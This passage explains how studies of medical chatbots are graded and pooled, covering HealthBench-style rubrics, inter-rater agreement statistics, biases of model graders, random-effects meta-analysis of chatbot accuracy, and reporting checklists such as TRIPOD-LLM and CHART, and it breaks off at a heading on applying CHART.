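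A clinical guideline covers open questions too, and readers can look it up, but guidelines differ between countries. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapts 79 conversations from HealthBench for Japan. HealthBench is an OpenAI test in which doctors wrote a rubric (a list of criteria with points attached) for each conversation. One of the 79, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, is about acute chest pain. Its translated rubric still required Brazilian emergency numbers, and none of 54 answers from 18 models met that criterion. After the team changed the number to Japan's 119, 48 of the 54 met it. One answer from Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.51 out of 1 with the translated rubric and 0.84 with the adapted one.

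The adapted rubrics will need updating too, since some depend on Japan's 2025 hypertension guidelines and its 2026 policy on catch-up HPV vaccination. Guidelines also describe typical patients. In their review of infectious disease studies, Gorenshtein and colleagues found that 14 of 31 judged correctness by whether an answer agreed with a guideline, without considering the clinical context. A chatbot that rightly departed from the guideline for an unusual patient could lose marks in such a study.

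A panel of doctors can judge questions that no guideline covers, but its verdict may hide disagreement among its members. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by doctors on whether an answer met a criterion. At least two doctors judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Doctors also disagree outside chatbot evaluation. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies had a concordance of 75.3% overall and 48% on borderline cases. A small panel can settle a disagreement by discussion or a vote, but replacing one member might reverse the verdict.

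Of the 137 early papers, 89 graded answers by the investigators' own opinion, which is the hardest standard for anyone else to reuse. That opinion can also shift between the first answer and the thirtieth without the investigator noticing.

Writing the standard as a rubric makes mistakes easier to find. Over a third of the problems that Hisada and colleagues corrected during quality control came from HealthBench, not from translation or differences between countries. One criterion deducted 8 points for desirable first-aid instructions. Another rubric awarded 7 points for stopping a medicine and also deducted 10 points for stopping it.

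*GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival benchmark, objects that HealthBench has no formal link between its criteria and medical evidence, so readers can't tell why one point matters more than another. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), clinicians tied every criterion that makes a medical claim to at least one source. When a guideline changes, a team with such a rubric can find the criteria that depend on it.

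### How the cut-off changes accuracy

Moving the cut-off from 4 to 5 could lower the clinic's figure from 80% to 50%, and the emergency study and the hip surgery review had this same difference in cut-off.

The choice can even change which of two chatbots looks better. Suppose each chatbot gives 100 answers:

| | Score 5 | Score 4 | Below 4 | Accuracy if 4 passes | Accuracy if only 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
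| First chatbot | 50 | 30 | 20 | 80% | 50% |
| Second chatbot | 40 | 50 | 10 | 90% | 40% |

Reporting the average score instead treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, although the first may separate a dangerous answer from a merely poor one. Reporting the number of answers at each score takes one line and lets readers apply any cut-off.

Graders can also become stricter or more lenient while the cut-off stays the same. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked the model Llama 3.3 to grade the completeness of HealthBench answers from 1 to 5, and counted anything below 4 as incomplete. Llama caught 27% of the incomplete answers at first, and 68% after the team added ten graded examples and told it to search for omissions.

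Llama was no better at telling complete answers from incomplete ones after the change, despite the large apparent improvement. The team measured this with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen complete answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incomplete one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Llama's was 0.65 before the change and 0.64 after it, so it had mainly become stricter.

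### Agreement between two graders

Papers often support their grades by reporting how often two graders agreed. But graders who accept almost everything will agree most of the time even if they never read the answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of answers on which the graders agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each grader accepts an answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

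Suppose two doctors each accept 90 of 100 answers. They both accept 85, both reject 5 and disagree about the other 10, so pₒ is 0.90. If each accepted 90% of answers at random, both would accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both would reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so pₑ is 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. If each doctor had accepted only half the answers and they had still agreed on 90%, kappa would have been 0.80.

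The lower figure is informative because the doctors agreed on only five of the 15 answers that at least one of them rejected. For a team that mainly wants to find bad answers, this disagreement matters more than the 90% figure.

Kappa can fall close to zero when almost everything passes. Two doctors independently reviewed each of the 1,020 criteria that Hisada and colleagues had adapted. Their verdicts matched on 93.7% of them, yet kappa was near zero. Both doctors approved 955 criteria, so they gave the same verdict on only one of the 65 that at least one of them flagged. Hisada and colleagues therefore treat the high agreement as a sign of good criteria, not of reliable reviewers.

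Other statistics correct for chance differently. Yau and colleagues, for example, used Gwet's AC1 to report agreement of 0.49 among their five specialists. For the two doctors above, kappa is 0.44 but AC1 is 0.88, so a reader who mistook Yau and colleagues' figure for a kappa could badly misjudge how well the specialists agreed. If a paper with two graders prints the four counts (85, 5, 5 and 5 for the two doctors), readers can calculate whichever statistic they prefer.

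### Blinding and training

Blinding keeps a grader's opinion of ChatGPT from affecting its marks. The clinic could remove the chatbots' names from the answers, put the answers in the same format and shuffle them before giving them to the doctors. A doctor who uses ChatGPT every day might still recognise its style, so the team can check whether the blinding worked by asking graders to guess who wrote each answer.

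Rater training aims to make graders apply the scale the same way. The graders score practice answers separately, compare their marks, and write rules for the cases they disagreed on. The clinic's two doctors might decide, for example, that an answer about a sore throat can't get a 4 unless it mentions trouble breathing. If they don't publish that rule, the hospital's graders can't follow it, however well the two doctors agree with each other.

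Training may not remove much disagreement if graders already have a detailed rubric. In the HealthBench data, consistent differences between strict and lenient doctors accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The choice of criterion accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% was specific to the case or random. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven unusually strict or lenient doctors, the rate of disagreement changed by only 0.06 percentage points. The clinic's doctors have more room to differ in strictness because they use a five-point scale without a rubric.

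Clearer questions with more context may reduce disagreement among the doctors a little. When a conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, the odds that they would disagree were about two and a half times as high. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. But missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

### How a model grades an answer

Doctors' time is expensive, so many teams have a model grade the answers. They give the model the patient's question, the chatbot's answer, a rubric and an instruction, such as to reply "met" or "not met" for each criterion. Software then turns the replies into a score.

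HealthBench, released in May 2025, works this way. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, and it contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation and gave them positive points for desirable content or negative points for errors and dangers. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 checks the criteria, and the score for one answer is:

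score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points

Suppose a rubric for the sore throat question gives 9 points for warning about trouble breathing, 6 for suitable pain relief and 5 for saying when to see a doctor, and subtracts 8 for recommending leftover antibiotics. An answer that covers pain relief and when to see a doctor but also recommends the antibiotics scores (6 + 5 − 8) / 20 = 0.15. If the grader misses the antibiotic recommendation, the score rises to 0.55.

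OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with doctors' using macro F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for "met" verdicts and one for "not met" verdicts. Each F1 score combines how often the grader is right when it gives that verdict with the share of the doctors' verdicts of that kind that it matches. Averaging the two prevents a grader from scoring well just by favoring the more common verdict. The doctors' verdict was "met" 77% of the time, so a model that always replied "met" would agree with them 77% of the time but have a macro F1 of only 0.44.

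GPT-4.1 graded answers with a macro F1 of 0.709, agreeing with the doctors about as well as they agreed with one another. It could reasonably replace one doctor, but not necessarily a panel, because different doctors' mistakes partly cancel out, whereas a single model may repeat the same mistake on every answer it grades.

Agreement between graders can also depend on which chatbot wrote the answers. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, had two separate groups of doctors grade answers to 250 cases. Agreement (macro F1) fell below 0.6 in 5.3–6.5% of cases for the three models with the highest agreement, but in 28.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. A single agreement figure for a whole study may therefore overstate agreement for some of the chatbots.

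Some newer graders seem to match doctors' verdicts more closely. Hisada and colleagues tested nine grading set-ups on 997 verdicts that doctors had settled by discussion. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, had the highest F1 (0.851), and GPT-6.1-Sol had the lowest (0.795). Two doctors scored 0.756 against each other. This comparison favours the models, because they were scored against settled verdicts and the doctors against each other's unsettled ones. The doctors were also still revising the rubrics while they graded.

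Like the chatbots under test, a model grader can give different results on different runs. When Hisada and colleagues had the same answers graded again with identical criteria, 7.3% of the verdicts changed.

### Biases and checks

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 medical studies that used models as graders. In the 13 studies whose agreement rates it compared, models agreed with experts 66–96% of the time, with a median of 83%. The median kappa across ten studies was 0.78. Agreement depends on how the expert standard is defined. In one study, a grader agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51%.

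Some studies report a correlation instead, which can hide a difference in strictness. A grader that always scores one point below the doctors correlates perfectly with them but never gives the same score.

Model graders also have some known biases:

- Position bias: when comparing two answers, a model may prefer the one it reads first.
- Length bias: it may give longer answers higher marks even if they are no better.
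- Self-preference: it may favour answers from itself or from related models.

Teams can reduce position bias by presenting each pair in both orders, and self-preference by using a grader from a different company. Few check for either of these or for length bias. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covered 49 studies, 36 of which did no bias testing. Three tested for position bias, two for self-preference and one for length bias. Thirteen of the 49 studies involved no human experts.

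Their review also raises the risk that a GPT model grading another GPT model's answers will approve a mistake because both lack the same piece of medical knowledge. Measuring the grader's agreement with doctors would reveal this only if the sample the doctors graded included such a mistake.

Self-preference may be less of a problem for current models. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) found no systematic self-preference in GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on four sets of medical cases. But *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) warns that self-preference could distort a comparison of chatbots even when the grader's overall agreement with doctors looks high, so a team should still check its own grader.

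A grader may also judge one quality well and another poorly. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five model graders in which even the best reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. It recommends checking a grader against doctors separately for each criterion.

### Harmful errors that leave the score unchanged

A grader can follow a rubric faithfully and still miss a dangerous mistake. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model insert one error, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug warning, into each of a set of chatbot answers to questions from HealthBench and two other benchmarks. They graded the original and altered answers with the benchmark's own rubric. Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample of the HealthBench pairs, and in about 80% of their reviews they judged that the error could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

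The most common result was a tie. On HealthBench, the team's measure of how reliably the original answer beat the damaged one was 0.599, where 0.5 is chance. In one example, an answer with a hundredfold dosing error scored the same as the safe version. Results were close to chance on HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor that uses real chats with clinicians. In Farrow and colleagues' sample, it has about two criteria per question, compared with 11 for HealthBench.

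Ties were still the most common result when Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2 regraded some of the HealthBench pairs, so changing the grader made little difference. The main problem was that the rubrics checked for things their writers had expected, and nobody can list every wrong dose in advance. The original answers may already have contained errors, but that doesn't explain why adding another error so often left the score unchanged.

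Omissions are also hard for model graders to judge. DeLucia and colleagues tested three models on 540 answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health, in which clinicians had marked harmful omissions. The models' AUCs were between 0.49 and 0.56, barely better than guessing. (They did somewhat better on HealthBench, at up to 0.66, but there the "clinician" verdicts came from GPT-4.1 applying doctors' criteria.)

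When a model and a clinician both rated an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. In one case, about exercise in pregnancy, the clinician's reason was that the answer lacked a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the model's was that it didn't list conditions that make exercise unsafe, such as pre-eclampsia. This case would still count as agreement in a kappa calculated from their verdicts.

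### The same texts, three model graders

Two teams that give the same answers and the same rubric to different models can still get different scores. Buckley and colleagues compared three models' average marks with doctors' on two sets of diagnostic cases:

| Grader | Landmark cases | Published case conferences |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 74% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 77% |
| GPT-5 | 59% | 80% |
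| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57% | 71% |

The differences don't follow a pattern a reader could correct for. Claude's average was 17 points below the doctors' on both of these sets but 4 points above theirs on emergency department cases. Gemini matched the doctors on the landmark cases and was 11 points below them on the case conferences.

A similar experiment used published trial reports instead of chatbot answers. Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston (2026), in *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, gave three models the same 20 reports and the same instructions. The models checked each report against the 37 items of CONSORT, a checklist of what a paper on a randomised trial should state, and scored each item 1, 0.5 or 0.

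| Grader | Average compliance | Reports scoring at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 80.8% | 5 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.4% | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.7% | 0 of 20 |

A journal that required a score of 90% would have accepted a quarter of the reports with ChatGPT as its grader and none with either of the other models. Agreement on individual points was also modest, with weighted kappas (which give partial credit for near misses) between 0.31 and 0.49. The models agreed almost completely on whether a report explained its background and objectives, and differed most on whether it said why the trial had ended.

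Part of that last difference may come from the scoring rules. A point that didn't apply to a trial counted as 0, so a model that marked a point as irrelevant would give a lower score than one that marked it as satisfied. The experiment can't show which model was most accurate, because no human experts scored the reports. Each model also graded each report only once, though random variation between runs is unlikely to explain a 26-point gap averaged over 740 scores.

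Even with human scores for one checklist, a team couldn't assume that a model would overscore by the same amount on another. In *Large Language Models and the Analyses of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines*, Forero, Abreu and colleagues (2025) had four chatbots grade reviews of medical research. The chatbots' scores averaged 23 to 30 points above the experts' on PRISMA, a checklist for systematic reviews, but only 6 to 14 points above on PRIOR, a checklist for reviews that summarise other reviews.

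A similar average doesn't guarantee similar grades either. ChatGPT came closest to the experts' average on PRIOR, but it had the lowest accuracy of the four on individual items (67.9%). Its mistakes in opposite directions had largely cancelled out.

### The grader has a version too

If the clinic grades with one model in March and another in September, its chatbot's score could change by 15 points even if the chatbot stays the same. The same could happen if the provider updates the grading model without renaming it. None of the 49 studies in Li, Akhtar and colleagues' review tested whether their grader's marks were stable over time.

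A paper that uses a model to grade answers needs to identify that model as precisely as the chatbot it tests, including the snapshot, settings and dates. It also needs to print the full instruction and rubric, and should say how many times the model graded each answer. For human graders, it should report their qualifications, their training and the rules they agreed on.

A team can keep a grader fixed by using an open model. Buckley and colleagues trained one, PrecepTron, on doctors' scores for between 2 and 46 cases per task, and released it for anyone to download. On three of five tasks, it agreed with doctors at least as well as they agreed with each other. It also reproduced the main findings of five published studies without new human grading. Other teams could use it to grade new chatbots by the same doctors' standards, although it would also copy any leniency in those doctors' marks.

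Even a fixed grader goes out of date. When Farrow and colleagues added a criterion against invented evidence, their grader caught 90.6% of the fabrications, but it also frequently flagged real studies as fake, especially those published after its training data ended. A team that replaces an ageing grader can have both graders score the same answers to see how much of any later change in scores comes from the grader.

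## What happens when the results are pooled

Suppose ten teams each run a study like the clinic's, and a reviewer wants a single figure for how accurate chatbots are on health questions. The teams choose different systems, questions and graders, so their percentages would differ even if each team asked a million questions. The reviewer can average the percentages but would find it much harder to say what the average describes.

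### An average of ten different true values

A fixed-effect meta-analysis assumes that all ten studies measure the same true value and that their results differ only by chance. A random-effects meta-analysis assumes that each study has its own true value, the score the team would have found with its own system, prompts and graders if it had asked an unlimited number of similar questions. These true values vary around an average, and tau (τ) is their standard deviation.

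The pooled result is still a weighted average, but tau now enters each study's weight:

Wᵢ = 1 / (SEᵢ² + τ²)

Here SEᵢ is the standard error of study i. Percentages are awkward to pool directly because they can't go above 100, so reviewers often convert them to log odds first, as *The performance of ChatGPT and other large language models on multiple‐choice questions* (2026) does. An accuracy of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so the log odds are the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39.

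Suppose each of the ten teams asked 70 questions, the average is 80%, and tau is 0.8 on the log-odds scale. Each study has a standard error of about 0.30, and the average has one of 0.27. The 95% interval for the average is then:

1.39 ± 1.96 × 0.27 = 0.86 to 1.92

Converted back to percentages, that is about 70% to 87%.

A tau of this size also gives the studies nearly equal weight. A study with 300 questions would count ten times as much as one with 30 under a fixed-effect analysis, but here it would count only about 1.3 times as much.

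The interval from 70% to 87% covers only the average. A hospital planning an eleventh study would want to know what true value to expect there, and for that it needs a prediction interval:

M ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

M is the pooled average, SE is its standard error, and t is a multiplier that is larger when there are fewer studies. Cochrane now takes t from a t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of studies. For ten studies, t is 2.26 and the prediction interval is about 37% to 96%. (An older version of the formula uses k − 2 degrees of freedom and gives 36% to 97%.) The reviewer can be fairly sure that the average is near 80%, but the eleventh team could still find that its chatbot is usually wrong or almost always right.

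Papers more often report I², the percentage of the variability in results that comes from heterogeneity and not from chance:

I² = τ² / (τ² + s²) × 100%

Here s² is the square of a typical study's standard error. In the example, I² is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.09), or 88%. It would be 99% if each team had asked 700 questions and 67% if each had asked 20, although the true values would be just as far apart. I² is a proportion, so readers need tau or the prediction interval to see how far the true values differ.

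*Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses* (Riley, Higgins and Deeks, 2011) illustrates the difference with two invented sets of ten trials of a blood pressure drug. Both sets give the same average benefit and the same 95% confidence interval, which excludes zero. In one set, I² is 0%, so the drug appears to work equally well everywhere. In the other, I² is 71% and the prediction interval includes zero, so in some places the drug may not work at all. Riley and colleagues also checked 44 Cochrane reviews that used random-effects models, and found that none correctly described the pooled result as an average of differing effects.

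### GPT-4 as a test for mental illness

*Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Leung, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of general-purpose models in mental health care. The review searched five databases for work from November 2022 to March 2026, screened 15,137 records and included 66 studies. Only eight had results similar enough to pool, which the review did with a random-effects model. Those eight tested whether OpenAI's models could detect depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress or suicide risk.

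The review pooled sensitivity, the share of people with a condition whom the test detects, and specificity, the share of people without the condition whom the test correctly identifies as not having it. Leung and colleagues analysed the two together because a test that flags more people tends to gain sensitivity and lose specificity.

| | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of estimates | 4 | 4 | 5 |
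| Pooled sensitivity | 83% | 70% | 61% |
| 95% interval | 38–97% | 13–97% | 33–82% |
| Prediction interval | 2–100% | 0–100% | 10–96% |
| I² | 91% | 93% | 67% |
| Pooled specificity | 77% | 96% | 94% |
| 95% interval | 52–91% | 95–96% | 88–96% |
| Prediction interval | 10–99% | 95–96% | 87–96% |
| I² | 95% | 82% | 36% |

The prediction interval for GPT-4's sensitivity is so wide that a new study could find that GPT-4 detects nearly everyone with a condition or nearly no one. Leung and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too heterogeneous, indirect and uncertain to justify routine unsupervised use. They also said the pooled figures should not be read as accuracy for any particular disorder.

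Cochrane encourages prediction intervals only when there are a reasonable number of studies, such as five or more, because with fewer they can be far too wide or too narrow. The prediction interval for GPT-3.5's specificity may be too narrow, since it spans only one percentage point even though an I² of 82% means that the studies disagreed well beyond chance.

One of the eight studies makes the 95–96% interval even harder to believe. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Detect Depression From User-Generated Diary Text Data*, found that GPT-3.5 had a specificity of 76% with a plain prompt and 72% when told to reason in steps. Fine-tuning raised these figures to 92% and 96%, but Leung and colleagues' rules excluded fine-tuned models. If the pool includes either of the lower figures, the interval can't fairly summarize the spread.

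### Three studies behind the GPT-4 figure

Shin and colleagues also tested GPT-4, on 428 diary entries by 91 users of a Korean app. Two more of the eight studies used a model from the same family. In *GPT-4 on Clinic Depression Assessment*, Lorenzoni, Velmovitsky and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 interview transcripts and asked whether each person was depressed. In *Evaluating the Efficacy of AI-Based Interactive Assessments Using Large Language Models*, Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a custom version of ChatGPT-4o that asked 115 people questions from a depression questionnaire and scored their replies. That study presumably counts towards the GPT-4 figure, since the review pooled results only for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and GPT-3.

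| Study | Reference standard | Set-up | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenzoni and colleagues | Questionnaire score | Simple prompt | 11% | 96% |
| | | Simple prompt with four examples | 78% | 67% |
| | | Detailed prompt with four examples | 56% | 75% |
| Shin and colleagues | Questionnaire scores and a psychiatrist's review | Plain prompt | 100% | 65% |
| | | Step-by-step prompt | 97% | 70% |
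| Jin and colleagues | Psychiatrist's diagnosis | Conversation, cut-off of 3 | 89% | 89% |

In Lorenzoni and colleagues' study, overall accuracy stayed between 69% and 71% with all three prompts, while sensitivity ranged from 11% to 78%. Adding four examples to the prompt mainly made GPT-4 more likely to answer "depressed". A reviewer who needs one sensitivity figure from this study has to choose among three very different ones, and that choice could considerably change the average of four pooled estimates.

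Jin and colleagues' result also depends on a cut-off. They chose a score of 3 because it gave the best balance between sensitivity and specificity among the same 115 people. The questionnaire's usual cut-off of 4 would have given a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 98%. They also didn't invite people with severe depression, for safety reasons, so their figures describe detection of milder cases.

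### The letter about GPT-4 and the reply

*Same Name, Moving Target* (Zhang, October 2026) raised a further problem with the pooled estimates. Over the period the review covered, "GPT-4" referred to at least three dated snapshots from 2023 and then to several releases of GPT-4o. Studies that reported only "ChatGPT" were even harder to match to a model, because OpenAI added GPT-4o to the free version in May 2024. The GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 estimates each drew on four studies, and each estimate might combine several models. In Zhang's view, the pooled GPT-4 estimate therefore matched no single system a clinician could use.

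Zhang also criticised the review for not extracting test dates. Another objection was that the abstract reported higher pooled sensitivity for GPT-4 than for the older models without mentioning that the reviewers hadn't tested the difference.

In *Authors' Reply*, published the same day, Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026) disputed the point about dates. An appendix to the review has a test-date field for every study and names the exact model snapshot for several. Where a paper gave no test date, the reviewers recorded the date as not explicitly reported. The confusion is understandable because the main article's examples of extracted details include the model's name and type but not the test date.

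Johnson and colleagues agreed with Zhang on the main point. They described each pooled estimate as an average across several closely related models and said that GPT-4's higher figure is not evidence that it is better than GPT-3.5. They also pointed out that treatments in medical reviews are rarely identical across studies. Cochrane accepts that averaging over a class of drugs can be reasonable if the question is about the class. But doctors can usually still prescribe the individual drugs, whereas an average over GPT-4 models may include some that the provider has retired.

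Zhang suggested using publication dates to narrow down which version a study used, since a paper published in September 2023 can't have used a snapshot released that November. This rules out later versions but not earlier ones. Jin and colleagues' paper came out in January 2026, 19 months after they built their chatbot. Shin and colleagues finished recruiting in April 2023 and published in September 2024. By then, OpenAI had released all three snapshots that Zhang lists.

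Zhang also asked whether the reviewers could repeat the analysis without the studies that didn't report a chatbot version. The reply doesn't include such an analysis. With only four estimates, excluding those studies might have left too few to pool.

The letter is right that the model version matters, but the prompt may matter more. Lorenzoni and colleagues raised GPT-4's sensitivity by 67 percentage points just by adding four examples to the prompt. Much of the disagreement between papers could have remained even if every paper had named the model snapshot it used.

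### Measuring the spread without explaining it

A reviewer can estimate tau from the scores and the sizes of the studies. To find out why the scores differ, the reviewer also has to know what each team did.

Suppose five of the ten teams in the earlier example tested an older snapshot and averaged 69%, while the other five tested a newer one and averaged 88%. If the teams report which snapshot they tested, the reviewer can separate the two groups, and tau within each group falls from 0.8 to about 0.53. The version accounts for a little over half of the variance between studies. If all ten teams report only "GPT-4", tau stays at 0.8, and the reviewer can't tell from the scores that the version mattered. The effects of different prompts and graders are also hidden unless the teams report them.

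Meta-regression extends this approach to several features at once by estimating how the result changes with each of them. It can fail even when reporting is complete. If all five teams with the newer snapshot also put examples in their prompts, no calculation can separate the snapshot's effect on their scores from the effect of the examples.

Cochrane advises against meta-regression with fewer than ten studies, and Leung and colleagues had four or five estimates per model. That was too few even to compare subgroups by disorder, prompting approach or reference standard. They also noted that many papers described their prompts incompletely. Cochrane treats explanations that reviewers devise after seeing the results as hypotheses at best, because some feature will nearly always distinguish the high-scoring studies from the low-scoring ones.

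The meta-analysis of biomedical multiple-choice questions did use meta-regression to look for differences between OpenAI's models. Exam studies suit this method better because there are many of them and they are scored with an answer key instead of by graders. But a comparison of GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 still can't distinguish between snapshots of each model if the papers don't specify which ones were tested.

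Some papers leave out the information a reviewer needs to pool their results. Most of the studies in *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, an October 2026 review, gave no confidence intervals or weights, so the reviewers could only plot the reported scores side by side, with no indication of which deserved more trust.

Some of the spread may also come from differences in how strictly the teams graded. A random-effects average corrects for this only if errors in both directions cancel out, which Cochrane considers unlikely. If most teams grade leniently, the average will be too high no matter how many studies the reviewer adds.

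### What more studies add

More studies do make the average more precise. The table below extends the worked example by adding studies of the same size while keeping tau the same.

| Number of studies | 95% interval for the average | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70–87% | 37–96% |
| 100 | 77–83% | 45–95% |
| 1,000 | 79–81% | 45–95% |

Pooling 1,000 studies would estimate the average almost exactly, but a hospital testing its own chatbot could expect nearly as wide a range of results as with fewer studies. The average might not match any chatbot's score. If half the studies tested a system that scores 69% and half tested one that scores 88%, the pooled figure would be close to 80%. The average would also depend on which systems the studies tested. If the next 500 teams all tested the better system, the average would rise even though no chatbot had improved.

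*Accuracy of Large Language Models in Answering Dental Examination Questions*, a meta-analysis from May 2026, pooled 39 studies and found an average accuracy of 63.7%. The 95% interval for that average was fairly narrow, at 60.3% to 67.1%, but the prediction interval ran from 29.7% to 91.7%. A fixed-effect analysis of the same studies, which ignores the differences between them, gave an interval of 64.1% to 65.6%, making the result look more than four times as precise.

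Restricting the analysis to ChatGPT-4 raised the average to 73.0% but left I² at 87%. Some of that heterogeneity probably comes from differences in exam difficulty, and some may come from different models behind the same name. There was too little evidence to tell whether Copilot's results were consistent. Its I² was only 25%, but its 95% interval ran from 14% to 100%.

### When two studies are the whole pool

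Pooled results are easier to interpret when each study has a control group, as drug trials do. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies that compared people working with a language model to people working alone.

However, Wang and colleagues had only two or three studies for each pooled result:

- For diagnosis and interpretation, two studies gave a risk ratio of 1.59 in favour of working with a model, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 32.74.
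- For combined scores on diagnosis and treatment, two studies gave an average gain of 4.9 percentage points, with an interval from 0.7 to 9.1. The prediction interval ran from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41.
- For time taken, three studies gave an average difference of 0.4 minutes, with an interval from 4.2 minutes faster to 5.0 minutes slower.

The gain of 4.9 points is statistically significant, but the prediction interval allows for a large loss in a new setting. The interval could be this wide even if the two studies largely agreed, because the multiplier t in Cochrane's formula is 12.71 for two studies, compared with 2.26 for ten. If Wang and colleagues used 12.71, their estimate of tau was at most about 3 points, and most of the interval's width came from having so few studies.

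The risk ratio's interval is also about as wide as a multiplier of 12.71 would make it. The usual multiplier of 1.96 would give an interval from about 1.0 to 2.5. Cochrane warns that the method with the larger multiplier can give excessively wide intervals with two studies, and that the usual method is very likely to give one that is too narrow, so it advises reviewers to compare both.

More studies could therefore narrow Wang and colleagues' prediction interval considerably, if the true gains are similar from place to place. The dental exam review already has 39 studies, and its prediction interval is wide mainly because true scores differ from study to study.

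## Reporting guidelines for medical studies and whether they change practice

Unless papers describe the model version, the prompts and the graders, a reviewer cannot test whether these explain differences in results. Since 2024, several groups of researchers and journal editors have published reporting guidelines for medical studies of language models. These guidelines are checklists of what a paper must state, not rules for how to run the study.

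### Three checklists

TRIPOD-LLM is the broadest of these guidelines. TRIPOD began in 2015 as a checklist for studies that predict a patient's diagnosis or outcome. The new version, *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, January 2025), has 19 main items divided into 50 subitems. It covers everything from building a model to testing one on a hospital ward, so researchers first choose one of four research designs and one of nine tasks, such as summarising records or answering questions at length. Of the subitems, 32 apply to every study and the others depend on these choices.

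CHART came out in August 2025 and covers only studies of chatbot health advice. Huo and colleagues drew 120 candidate items from their review of the 137 early papers and invited 1,043 people to rate the items. Of these people, 531 completed both rounds of a Delphi survey, in which participants vote, see the group's votes and comments, and vote again. A panel of 48, including four patient partners, then settled the list in three four-hour meetings. The resulting list has 12 items and 39 subitems. Researchers who had published chatbot studies tried the draft on other people's papers, which led to only minor changes. This process shows wide agreement about what papers should report, but it didn't test whether studies that follow the list are easier to repeat or compare.

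MI-CLEAR-LLM is narrower, covering how a team chose, accessed and prompted a model and leaving grading to other guidelines. The first version, from September 2024, had six items and mainly covered studies that used chat websites. Park, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports*, expanded it to eight categories and added APIs and models that researchers run on their own computers. Mese added another consensus checklist, REFINE, in February 2026.

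The table compares the first three on ten details that affect a chatbot's score.

| Detail | TRIPOD-LLM | CHART | MI-CLEAR-LLM (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Yes | Yes, for both the model and the chatbot | Yes, ideally the exact snapshot |
| Date of the queries | Yes, for closed models | Yes, with city and country | Yes, for closed models |
| Access route | Only as part of how the team obtained the outputs | Yes | Yes, with the reason for choosing it |
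| Settings such as temperature | Yes, for most designs | Only for a new or modified model | Yes |
| Prompts | How the team developed them | All prompts, their sources and how the team developed them | Exact text of representative prompts, and all of them if feasible |
| Repeated runs | Consistency of outputs, where relevant | Any check of reproducibility | Number of attempts, how the team combined them, and their reliability |
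| Full answers | Only whether the study data are available | Yes | No |
| Reference standard | Comparison with a gold standard, for some tasks | Yes | No |
| Graders | Qualifications, instructions and agreement | Number and characteristics | No |
| Blinding | No | Yes | No |

No single checklist fully covers all ten details, but CHART and MI-CLEAR-LLM together do. The checklists differ importantly on prompts. Authors can satisfy TRIPOD-LLM's items on prompting by explaining how they designed their prompts, without printing any. Park and colleagues cite a radiology study in which changing "Calculate" to "Determine" in a request for a liver imaging category produced substantially different outputs. A second team couldn't tell from a description of the prompt which verb the first had used.

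Park and colleagues also make one recommendation about method rather than reporting, which is to use a separate API call for each question. They consider chat websites generally unsuitable for measuring accuracy on stand-alone questions, because earlier messages in a conversation can influence later answers. This is good advice for a team that wants to measure the model. But the clinic is testing what its patients see, so it would do better to keep using the website and open a new conversation for each question.

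### Applying CHART to the clinic's study

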